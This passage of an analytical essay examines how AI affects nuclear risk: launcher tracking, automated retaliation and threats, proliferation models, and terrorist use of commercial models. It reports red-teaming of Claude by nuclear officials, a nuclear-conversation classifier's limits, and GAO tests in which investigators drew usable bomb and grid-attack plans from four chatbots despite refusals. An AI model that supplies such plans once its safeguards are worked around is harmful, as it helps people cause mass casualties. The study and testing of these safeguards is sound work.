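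The same assumption could also make the defender look more vulnerable than it is. The first explosions would warn the other crews to move, and drones following one launcher cannot watch another. If the attacker always destroyed nine launchers and always missed the tenth, *q* would still average 0.9, but the chance of a survivor would be 100%. So an average of 0.9 is compatible with anything from a 10% to a 100% chance that at least one launcher survives.

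The attacker would not know which of these cases it faced. It could practise tracking in peacetime, but it could not rehearse the whole strike, and the defender might be saving its best decoys for a war. In the all-or-nothing case, a 10% chance of failure means a 10% chance of facing all ten launchers. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who joined Winter-Levy in the interview, asked whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. An error with submarines would be even worse because one boat could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

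A surviving launcher deters only if it can still receive an order and its missile can get past any defences. An attacker might therefore try to cut the links between leaders and launchers instead of finding every launcher. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics. Many players who had a way to hack the opponent's nuclear command system used it. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with such access launched a nuclear attack. This shows that some experienced people will choose a nuclear strike in a simulated crisis with no AI advising them. The figures don't measure how much the access mattered, because some of the groups might have attacked without it.

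### Fear without the capability

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat a disarming strike even if the attacker had AI far beyond human ability. But it adds that unjustified fear of one could still make states quick to fire in a crisis.

Outsiders cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles or aircraft. It is also hard for a state to reassure a rival that it cannot find the rival's launchers, because proving this would require revealing how its intelligence works, which would teach the rival how to hide better. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that beliefs about AI progress, as well as the progress itself, affect the nuclear risks that countries accept.

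A worried state has three main responses, with different dangers.

**Scattering the launchers** makes them harder to hit and is fairly safe as a peacetime routine. In a crisis, however, a rival might see launchers leaving their bases as preparation for an attack, and commanders have a harder time supervising crews spread across the countryside.

**Building more weapons** works too, but can become expensive. If better tracking raised *q* from 0.9 to 0.99, a state with ten launchers would need about 105 to restore its 65% chance of having a survivor. Its rival would see the extra launchers as a new threat and might build more warheads and sensors in response. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, expects military AI to intensify this kind of arms race because each side fears falling behind.

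*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) says that China is on course to go from roughly 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035. Fear of American tracking could explain this build-up, but so could fear of American missile defences or a wish for the status of a larger arsenal, and we cannot tell from the number of warheads which motive matters most.

**Planning to fire early** is the most dangerous response, and it makes the least sense against a strong enemy. A state that launched everything at the United States would still face retaliation from American submarines, so it would have a reason to launch only if its leader thought an attack was coming anyway. A leader who fears losing his weapons over years has more reason to make threats, or perhaps to use a few weapons to shock the other side into stopping. Russian doctrine might also make early use seem more acceptable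 in Moscow than elsewhere. Zatsepina cites research that traces Russian thinking about deterrence to a tradition of pre-emption and control of escalation.

Fear of AI could also lead to a preventive war, meaning an attack on a rival before it becomes too strong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. If governments believed that the first state to control AGI could dominate all others, they would have an incentive to attack a rival before it gained that control. The incentive would be strongest if the rival could not credibly promise to hold back. This is a plausible motive for war, but a weaker one for using nuclear weapons, since a government could attack data centres with conventional missiles or sabotage. The state under attack might respond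 with a nuclear threat.

### Perimeter and the proposed American version

A state that fears losing its leaders and command links can prepare a way to retaliate without them. The Soviet Union did this with Perimeter. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe how it worked once someone had switched it on:

1. A network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors looked for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
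2. If it detected one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership.
3. If the link was dead, the system assumed that the leaders had been killed.
4. It then passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

A person therefore still had to decide on the launch. A system like this could reduce the risk of war, because leaders who trust that retaliation will follow even if they are killed have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Requiring an actual explosion on Soviet soil also protected against the kind of false alarm that radars and satellites had produced.

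Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American equivalent in War on the Rocks in 2019. They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones were leaving a president too little time to respond, so the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence".

The case for an American system of automated retaliation is weaker than the Soviet case was. American submarines can wait for orders after an attack, and if the problem is getting an order to them, stronger communications and a clear line of succession would help without handing the decision to a machine. Automating the decision would also conflict with the Pentagon's 2022 commitment to keep a human in the loop. The ChinaTalk episode on nuclear weapons and AI included a similar argument, that Russia needs an automated chain of command but the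 United States does not. Rendall and colleagues expect automated decisions to appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

### Automation as a way to threaten

Perimeter was for retaliation, but a state could also use automation to get away with aggression. A threat to start a nuclear war over a small neighbour is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably lead to the attacker's destruction. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested a "threat that leaves something to chance" instead, in which a leader creates a risk that war will start even if he would prefer to avoid it.

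Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A computer with authority to launch could work the same way, because it would not take into account that launching was suicidal unless someone had programmed it to.

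In simple terms, let *p* be the chance that the threatener uses nuclear weapons if the target resists, *C* the damage this would do to the target, and *V* the value to the target of resisting. The target should back down if:

*pC* > *V*

Automation is supposed to work by raising *p*.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with two samples of British citizens and one of members of parliament (MPs). Participants read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, he kept control of the decision. In the other, he announced that an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or the deployment of strike aircraft. British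 and American intelligence confirmed the order in both versions, and in the second they also confirmed that the system was on.

| | Citizens, September 2023 | Citizens, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Explicit threats each person read | One of the two | One of the two | Both, in random order |
| Text stressed that the final decision lay with a computer or with Putin | Yes | No | No |
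| Effect of automation on the perceived chance of Russian nuclear use | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change (about 39% in both versions) |
| Effect on willingness to defy the threat | Down | No significant change | Support down about 9 points |
| Effect on the perceived risk of accidental use | Up over 13 points | Up | No significant change |

In the first sample, 20% strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the threat that Putin controlled. Between 42% and 47% of participants still supported defying the threat, depending on the version. The fall among MPs was about ten people, or only 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale of support.

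The MPs thought nuclear use equally likely in both versions, so *p* had not changed, yet they were less willing to resist when a computer was in charge. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate in that version, because nobody can bargain with a computer. MPs might also have found it easier to explain to voters why they had backed down. The experiment did not test either explanation.

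In their War on the Rocks article, Schwartz and Horowitz write that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. Only the first sample, whose text most strongly emphasised that a computer would decide, clearly showed both effects.

*Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of the study, reports that participants in all three samples also read a vaguer warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. The MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 34% after the vague warning, 38.5% after the explicit threat that Putin controlled, and 39.1% after the automated one. A leader trying to make a threat more believable to these MPs would have gained much more by making it explicit than by automating it.

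The experiment also gave automation an advantage it might not have in a crisis, because participants knew that the system was on. A real government would be unsure whether the system existed and whether Putin had kept a secret way to switch it off. He would have good reason to keep one, since a computer error could otherwise get him killed. But if NATO suspected that he had, the threat would be much less convincing. The study measured only how the targets of a threat might react, so it cannot show whether any leader would give up control to make one.

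### Where deliberate use becomes accident or miscalculation

An automated threat is deliberate because a leader who makes one knows it could lead to nuclear war and uses that danger to get what he wants. A nuclear threat is also deliberate if a leader makes it because his rival really has become better at finding his launchers.

A leader who fires because he is wrongly convinced that his enemy can find every launcher has miscalculated. If he knows the capability is uncertain and prepares for it anyway, his view is still broadly correct.

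Software could help turn reasonable caution into a false belief that an attack is coming. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials gave it mostly data that confirmed their suspicions, which biased its results. Those results contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during Able Archer, a NATO exercise. A modern AI system could have the same bias if it were trained on intelligence reports by analysts who already expected an attack.

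If a state adopts launch on warning because it fears for its missiles, a launch after a false alarm would be an accident. But an automated threat could lead to a launch even if nothing malfunctioned. Suppose NATO sends strike aircraft to escort an evacuation from Estonia. Russian sensors correctly detect them, and the system launches as its designers intended. Putin would have miscalculated in advance, by assuming that any such flight would be an attack. NATO could also miscalculate, by deciding that the system was a bluff and crossing the line while the system was switched on.

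## Proliferation: whether AI helps states or groups obtain nuclear weapons

The wars described so far would involve states that already have nuclear weapons. A tenth state could also acquire them, as could a group with no territory to retaliate against.

Writers on AI and proliferation often run together three very different projects:

- **A state's weapons programme** makes its own nuclear material and aims for several weapons that work reliably. It takes years, large plants and a big skilled workforce.
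- **A crude nuclear device** would be a single weapon that a group built from material somebody else had made. It would not have to fit on a missile, but it would have to produce a nuclear explosion.
- **A radiological weapon**, or "dirty bomb", spreads radioactive contamination without a nuclear explosion.

A radiological weapon is by far the easiest to obtain, since hospitals and factories around the world use radioactive sources. In a 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, scavengers took apart a radiotherapy machine from an abandoned clinic. Four people died, and more than 100,000 went for contamination checks. An attack could cause similar fear and an expensive clean-up, but it would not destroy a city. AI probably adds little to this risk, because a lack of expertise is not the main reason such attacks have been rare.

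### Where AI could help, stage by stage

A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. States produce it by enriching uranium or by extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) suggests that language models could guide decisions about both processes. That would help a state that has plants to run, but the state would still need uranium, machinery and years of operation. It would not help a group that has no plant.

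AI looks most useful as a source of expertise. Models can already explain published science, find mistakes in calculations and write simulation code. They may be less able to supply tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn on the job. The states with most to gain are probably those with some nuclear industry but few specialists. Allison and Herzog count about ten technologically advanced countries that know the whole process of making nuclear fuel and have chosen not to build weapons. Those countries already have experts and refrain for political reasons.

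States that already have nuclear weapons could also use AI in their weapons research. Participants in a roundtable described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) expected AI to automate data-rich parts of this research, such as simulations of explosions and studies of ageing warheads. They considered this one of the less risky uses of AI. It would improve existing arsenals without adding a new nuclear-armed state.

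AI could help run 3D printers and automated machine tools, which might let a state make parts it would otherwise have to buy abroad under export controls. Better simulation could also replace some tests that other governments might notice. But people would still have to obtain the machines, handle dangerous materials and check that the parts are good enough. Allison and Herzog cite Alexander Montgomery's argument that states often struggle to absorb new technology into nuclear programmes. They reply that AI is different because it is a general commercial product, so many states will already have people who can use it well. They compare this to Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the military's drone operations.

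A state usually wants a weapon small and sturdy enough to deliver by missile or aircraft. AI could help with design and guidance (a case from Yemen in the next section involves missile software), but it cannot replace flight tests. A non-state group would only need to get one device to one place. AI might help it plan the journey, but border guards and police could still find the device.

The last stage, concealment, matters throughout a state's programme. AI could help a government disguise its purchases or spread work across sites that attract less attention, but inspectors and intelligence agencies can also use AI to look for these activities. A group has no large plant to hide, but it has to deal with sellers, smugglers or insiders, any of whom might be an informant.

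### Fissile material as the barrier for groups

Most specialists regard obtaining fissile material as the main obstacle to a group building a nuclear bomb. Producing the material takes an industrial effort far beyond any known terrorist organisation, while the basic science has been public for decades. Governments have therefore concentrated on securing the material, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540 obliges every state to keep it away from non-state actors. There is no public evidence that any group has obtained enough for a weapon.

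Theft is the most serious challenge to this argument. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, who worked at a nuclear facility in Podolsk, Russia, took home about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in small amounts over several months. The facility's staff did not notice, and police caught him by chance. Security in Russia improved greatly afterwards, but the case shows that an insider can get past security that would stop outsiders.

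The record of attempts to buy nuclear weapons or material is more reassuring. Aum Shinrikyo, the sect behind the Tokyo sarin attack, had money, scientists and contacts in Russia. It looked into buying a warhead and mining uranium in Australia, but succeeded at neither. In 2006 and 2010, Georgian police arrested smugglers who had offered small samples of highly enriched uranium to undercover agents. Other deals may have gone undetected. AI could help a buyer search for sellers and spot frauds, but it can't create a supply, and police could use the same tools to run more convincing stings.

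Insiders are the likeliest place for AI to weaken the barrier. Shaw and colleagues describe how software could find and influence the people who work with nuclear weapons:

1. Phones and other devices leave records of where people go and what they do. A phone can exchange as many as 200 pieces of data with a mobile mast, and some of this ends up for sale.
2. AI combines the records to work out who works at a sensitive site and what their daily routines are.
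3. It sorts those people into groups by what might move them, such as anger or political loyalty.
4. It writes a different message for each person and sends it to a private phone or account, where the employer will not see it.

Shaw and colleagues mainly worried that an adversary would harass, deceive or extort staff to weaken a country's nuclear forces. The idea that a group could use this method for theft is an inference. However, groups have watched nuclear staff without AI. In 2015, Belgian police investigating people linked to the Paris attacks found hours of secretly filmed video of a senior official at a nuclear research centre. It remains unclear what the suspects wanted from him.

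Finding a willing insider would be hard even with good software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 of a site's 5,000 employees would give in to bribery or blackmail. A group uses software that flags 4 of them, but also flags 1% of the other employees, for a total of 54 names. If the group approaches all 54, and each of the 50 loyal employees has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The group could instead approach one person at a time, but each approach would have only about a 1 in 14 chance of reaching someone willing. A willing insider would still have to get the nuclear material past guards, detectors and colleagues.

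The calculation depends heavily on whether employees report strange messages. People who fear exposure may keep quiet, so a blackmailer would target them.

If fissile material is the main barrier, it does not follow that help with the other stages is harmless. Let *m* be the chance that a group obtains enough material, and *e* the chance that it then makes and delivers a working weapon. The chance of success is:

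*m* × *e*

Suppose *m* is 1 in 1,000 and *e* is 1 in 10, again with invented numbers. The group then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If AI raised *e* to 1 in 2, that chance would rise fivefold, to 1 in 2,000. The difficulty of getting the material would still cap it at 1 in 1,000, even with perfect expertise. But AI could also raise *m* indirectly, because a group that believes it could use the material has more reason to try to steal it.

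### Allison and Herzog's race between hiding and finding

States can make their own nuclear material, so the question is whether others detect a weapons program in time. Allison and Herzog describe a race between technologies that help a state build weapons in secret and technologies that help others find out. Their study covers only states.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors concentrate on fissile material because the plants that make it are large or leave detectable traces, whereas assembling a weapon is much harder to observe. Inspectors still largely missed Iraq's secret programme until 1991, and the IAEA then gained wider powers in countries that agreed to them.

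Allison and Herzog expect the ability to hide a nuclear weapons programme to improve steadily, because companies sell better AI and machine tools for reasons unrelated to weapons. As a general-purpose model gets better at mathematics and engineering, it will also become more useful to a weapons designer. Detection tends to improve in jumps, usually after a crisis, because governments and international bodies have to fund, test and agree on each new tool. AI also helps with detection. The organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban uses machine learning to tell earthquakes from explosions, and intelligence agencies use pattern recognition to find suspicious trade.

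Their model gives each side a score. *P* is the ability to hide a programme, *D* is the ability to detect one, and the Relative Advantage Index is the gap between them at time *t*:

RAI(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*)

They start *P* at 20 and *D* at 50, so detection leads by 30 points. *P* then follows an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, where *g* is its growth rate:

*P*(*t*) = 120 / (1 + 5*e*^(−*gt*))

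Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The gap determines the chance of detecting a secret programme:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + *e*^(κ × RAI))

The constant κ sets how sharply the chance of detection changes with the gap, and is 0.4 for today's methods. If detection leads by 10 points, the chance of finding a programme is about 98%. If it trails by 10 points, the chance is about 12%. The chance never falls below 10%, because secrets can always leak.

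Allison and Herzog assume that states worldwide start secret programmes at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. For each of ten years, they multiply this rate by the chance that a programme escapes detection, then add up the results. The total, *R*, is the expected number of undetected attempts, and the chance of at least one is 1 − *e*^(−*R*).

They model three speeds of progress for the hiding side. In "Limited AI", its capability initially doubles about every three years and AI models stall at the level of a capable graduate student. In "Disruptive AI" it doubles about every two years, and in "Transformative AI" every seven months. They combine each speed with two paths for detection. The ordinary path adds 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. A crash programme of new sensors and AI-assisted monitoring adds 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6 and raises κ to 0.6.

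Finally, they repeat the exercise with opportunism, meaning that more states try to obtain nuclear weapons once hiding becomes easy. The rate of attempts then approaches four times its original level as the hiding side's lead becomes very large.

| Chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years | Limited AI | Disruptive AI | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detection | 16% | 23% | 33% |
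| Crash programme | 0.3% | 12% | 32% |
| Ordinary detection, with opportunism | 16% | 30% | 76% |
| Crash programme, with opportunism | 0.3% | 12% | 59% |

Most of these results depend on when hiding overtakes detection. Before that point nearly every attempt fails, and soon after it nearly 90% succeed. Without opportunism, *R* is therefore close to 0.05 × 0.9 times the number of years left after that point. With ordinary detection, hiding overtakes detection after about 6.3 years in Limited AI, 4.4 in Disruptive AI and 1.1 in Transformative AI. The crash programme delays this to 7.2 years in Disruptive AI, but only to 1.4 in Transformative AI, because most of its upgrades arrive too late.

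In Limited AI, the crash programme delays the point at which hiding overtakes detection by four years, to about 10.3 years under the model's equations. The programme looks like an almost complete solution because the simulation ends four months before that point, but the risk would return without further upgrades. Allison and Herzog built this into the model by capping detection at 82, even with the crash programme, while letting hiding reach 120.

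Several other assumptions deserve doubt:

- **Detection today looks too good.** With a 30-point lead, the formula gives a chance of detection above 99.9%, although Allison and Herzog say they chose κ to match an IAEA target of about 90%. If one secret programme in ten escaped throughout the decade, the 0.3% in the table would be about 5%.
- **The rate of attempts may be too low.** They check it against secret programmes that came to light after 1991. That count can't include any that nobody found.
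- **Nobody has measured the speed of the hiding side.** The seven-month doubling time comes from general AI capabilities. A state's ability to run an enrichment plant in secret may grow much more slowly.

The paper also overstates how much better detection would reduce the risk in the fastest scenarios. Under its own formula, raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would cut that risk by about 6%, not by half as the paper claims, because the share of attempts that escape detection would fall only from 90% to 85%.

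Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to organise thinking about the race, not as a forecast, and they published a version that readers can run with their own numbers. Its most useful lesson is that a better sensor does little good if it arrives after states have learned to hide from it. If AI improves very quickly, they recommend putting more effort into controls on AI models and equipment, and into reducing states' reasons to want a bomb.

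How states would react is less certain. Allison and Herzog use Vipin Narang's distinction between "hedging" (building up nuclear skills without deciding to make a weapon), "hiding" and "sprinting" openly for a bomb. Easier concealment might tempt a hedging state to hide. A sudden improvement in detection might make a hiding state give up, or sprint before anyone could stop it. The model does not include the risk of a sprint, so it may make the crash programme look safer than it would be.

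### Nuclear questions put to AI models

AI developers have unusual difficulty testing for nuclear risks because they may not know which answers are dangerous. In the United States, the people who know work for the government, and much of what they know is classified.

In April 2024, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US warheads. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude, meaning they tried to get dangerous information out of it. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported on the tests in November, a month after President Biden called for AI safety tests in classified settings.

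In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier it had built with NNSA and the national laboratories. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) explains that it is meant to distinguish a scientist asking about reactors from a spy looking for weapons secrets. NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that it could share outside the classified system. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, tested it on made-up conversations and sent the scores to NNSA, which checked them. The two then refined the classifier and repeated the process. Using made-up conversations protected both Anthropic's user data and NNSA's secrets.

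The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful test conversations and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the test conversations were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* reports more than 300 test prompts, so only about 80 were harmless. With so few harmless conversations, the true rate of false alarms could still be nearly 4%. Almost no conversations in real use are harmful, so even a much lower rate could mean that most of the classifier's alarms were false, as with a missile-warning sensor.

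Once the classifier was running on a share of Claude's traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarised several flagged conversations together, correctly classed them as harmless. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. That is encouraging, but the testers wrote deliberately alarming prompts, and a weapons engineer would have good reason to make his questions look ordinary.

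Anthropic's announcement gives no results from the NNSA red-teaming, so outsiders cannot tell how much Claude could have helped anyone. It also doesn't give the number of real users the classifier caught trying to misuse the model. The classifier covers only Claude and cannot monitor an open-weight model that somebody runs on their own computers.

A political dispute then put the partnership in doubt. Salem (2026) reports in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions. The Department of Energy, which includes NNSA, said it was reviewing all its Anthropic contracts. A company that lost this partnership could not replace NNSA with a private partner, because nobody else could legally check its models against classified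 weapons information.

OpenAI has published somewhat more about its methods, at least for o1, an older model released in 2024. It had nine radiological and nuclear experts question a version of o1 that lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests. It also gave its models 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering and proliferation, and another 87 that required expert or tacit knowledge. OpenAI reports that o1 beat its predecessor, GPT-4o, by 20% on the set of 222. Multiple-choice tests can show that a model knows more than earlier ones did, but they are weak evidence of whether it could help someone complete a project they had previously failed to complete.

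Developers publish the results of such tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Early in 2026, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 still had a heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. By July, the weapons thresholds in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covered only chemical and biological weapons. The thresholds in the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, also cover only those two categories, and its table of contents lists no nuclear section.

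Anthropic may still be testing for nuclear risks despite this change, since it could leave classified tests out of a public document. The September card also has a separate threshold for AI that could automate the work of top research teams, and gives weapons development as one example of that work. It concludes that Mythos 5.1 does not reach this threshold. But a model that couldn't do most of a team's research, and so fell below the threshold, could still help a small weapons programme fill its gaps.

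### Whether AI replaces scarce experts

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, doubts that filters like Anthropic's achieve much. She is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. According to the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, she called the company's promise "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so a model that was never trained on nuclear secrets cannot reveal them. Briefly's digest of the same WIRED article includes the related point that the original science is 80 years old and building a bomb is a solved problem.

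Khlaaf's argument is strong if a new programme lacks secret information, but weaker if it lacks people who can apply published science. Allison and Herzog emphasise the lack of people. They also cite research in which models produced new proofs and chemical reaction mechanisms, which suggests that a model can sometimes work out things that were not in its training data. But a design produced this way may be wrong, and the programme would need someone who could recognise the errors.

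Anthropic's biology tests offer some evidence on whether AI can replace experts. For the September card, five teams of biologists, each with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the teams also included plant disease specialists. Those two teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best of the other three teams beat one of them on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

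The same card describes the limits of this help. When red-teamers used the model to plan biological and chemical attacks, it made errors of scale and gave figures that turned out to be guesses. Participants who knew how to challenge the model caught these mistakes, but the others tended to carry them forward. The participants all had prior scientific training and worked only on paper.

If nuclear work is similar, AI would help a team of competent scientists more than a group with no scientists. The team could catch many of the model's errors, and if it worked for a government, it might also have the laboratories to check the rest. A group without scientists would probably have to trust the model on the steps where a mistake would ruin its only supply of nuclear material. So AI seems more likely to shorten a capable state's programme than to give a terrorist group a bomb, although the evidence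 comes from another field and the most relevant tests are secret.

NNSA could reduce this uncertainty without publishing anything dangerous. It could give two teams of physicists with no weapons experience the same classified set of engineering problems, let only one team use a current model, and publish only the difference between their scores. The test would have to include open-weight models, since no filter could remove people's access to them. A small gap would support Khlaaf's view, while a large one would mean that a shortage of experts no longer holds back new programmes as much as governments have assumed.

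## How non-state actors obtain AI of military use

A group can cause a crisis between nuclear-armed states with conventional rockets, drones or hacking, and AI can help with all three. Much of that help comes from ordinary commercial models, since a model that writes business software can also write navigation software. It therefore makes sense to define AI of military use by what it does:

- **Targeting and intelligence:** finding people or objects and working out where they are. A model might link one person's accounts on several platforms, or work out where someone took a photograph.
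- **Guidance and navigation:** keeping a rocket or drone stable and steering it to a target.
- **Drone autonomy:** letting a drone act without a pilot. This ranges from flying the last few hundred metres alone to choosing whom to attack.
- **Cyber operations:** breaking into networks to steal data or disrupt systems.
- **Forged media:** producing fake images, recordings or documents. Extremists already use AI for propaganda, and similar tools can imitate a real official.

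Non-state groups can obtain AI of military use through commercial services, open-weight models, theft, state sponsors, drones they buy or capture, and insiders. These routes differ mainly in who could block them.

### Commercial services

With a subscription, a group can use some of the most capable AI in the world without expensive hardware or specialist staff. The developer runs the model on its own servers, so it can block requests, look for misuse and close accounts.

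The best-documented attempt to build weapons this way appears in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse of the company's Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found a cell in northern Yemen that was working on three missile programmes:

- a guided rocket with a cheap, phone-class flight computer and homing guidance for the last part of its flight
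- a multi-stage ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres
- a family of missiles called "R2000", which included a hypersonic glide vehicle

The cell used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in place of human software engineers. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the cell's requests.

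The cell test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, because within hours the cell's members were asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever had a working weapon. It banned their accounts, but by then they had built a set of simulation tools that ran offline without Claude, so the ban could not stop them from using those tools.

The case is better evidence of the cell's aims than of its ability to build a missile. A long-range missile also needs engines, heat-resistant materials and many flight tests, and Anthropic says it saw only a limited part of the programme. The people in Anthropic's weapons cases already had relevant expertise and access to hardware, so the case doesn't show what beginners could do with the same model.

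Anthropic did not name the group. The National (2026) linked the cell to the Houthis, who control northern Yemen. Antonia Juelich, who studies terrorism and technology at Cambridge, treats the link as fact in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), a Lawfare article that Homeland Security News Wire (2026) reprinted in part. The link is still an inference, though a reasonable one, since it would be hard to test rockets in Houthi territory without Houthi consent.

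Juelich's research is the best evidence of routine AI use by a terrorist organisation. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, in the summer of 2025 and early 2026. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* gives the fullest summary of her results. Interviewees from both main factions said they had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They asked for help identifying captured weapons, fixing faults, improving explosives, planning attacks and working out why attacks had failed.

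Between 2023 and 2025, foreign operatives brought laptops to the camps of the faction aligned with Islamic State to train commanders in using AI. One session reportedly had 30 to 50 participants. Each faction set up a special unit to manage its AI accounts and pay for subscriptions. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves, so they sent questions to the unit or their commanders and received the answers from them. According to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026), leaders limited access to keep control over how members used AI.

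One former member said his faction had once sent 200 fighters on an attack and lost 60. He said it had learned, with AI's help, that 20 fighters were sometimes enough. When government forces dug trenches around their bases, the group used a chatbot to help work out how to cross them on motorcycles.

Juelich's interviews are strong evidence that Boko Haram used AI widely, but weaker evidence of how much it helped. She did not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, and she does not claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Former members may misremember or exaggerate. One told her, "There is nothing we haven't received an answer on" (Modern Ghana, *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*), but others said the tools sometimes refused. AI skills also spread through the same jihadist networks as drone knowledge and battlefield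 tactics, so members may have credited AI with improvements that came partly from the visiting trainers.

In the spring of 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, tested commercial AI safeguards by asking ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help planning terrorist attacks, without telling the developers. Investigators chose two platforms at random for a bomb scenario and two for an attack on the electrical grid, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). All four platforms applied safeguards at some point, such as refusing requests or suspending an account, but the investigators still got usable information from each in less than 12 hours.

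GAO published the results in November 2026 and judged the plans largely viable. Experts it consulted confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the attacks on the grid would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Site visits showed that one plan put roads in the wrong place and another overlooked high walls that would have blocked the view of the target.

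The investigators had assembled the plans from the models' answers, outside sources and their own experience. A beginner might therefore have done worse.

GAO tested each platform only once. One success is weak evidence of how often a platform's safeguards fail, because even safeguards that fail in just 5% of such attempts could have failed in that test. Four successes in four tests are more informative. If all four platforms were equally likely to fail, the failure rate would have to be at least 47% for four successes to happen more than 5% of the time.

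Safeguards that rarely fail might still not stop a patient group. If they fail 5% of the time, a group that makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the developer closes its accounts first.

All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. OpenAI gave its newer GPT-6 Astra the prompts that had led to three unacceptable answers, and the model refused them. But closing accounts does not always keep users out for long. Anthropic describes another case in which the operator of a service that gave biologists unauthorised access to AI models returned within days of a ban. The main barrier on this route is the developer's ability to recognise a returning customer. The group also still has to build or buy whatever the model has helped it plan.

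### Open-weight models

Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model and run it privately. The developer can't see their requests or cut off their access, and users can modify the model. How useful this is to a group depends on how much capability it gives up by choosing an open-weight model.

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested several Claude models, which are closed, against Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China. Some of the tests also included GLM 5.2, another Chinese open-weight model.

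In the intelligence tests, models had to work out where 6,000 social media photographs were taken, without any tools, and where 1,697 Twitter users lived, using a week of their posts and a search tool. In the weapons tests, models wrote software for a simulated small drone, then tested and revised it over a limited number of flights.

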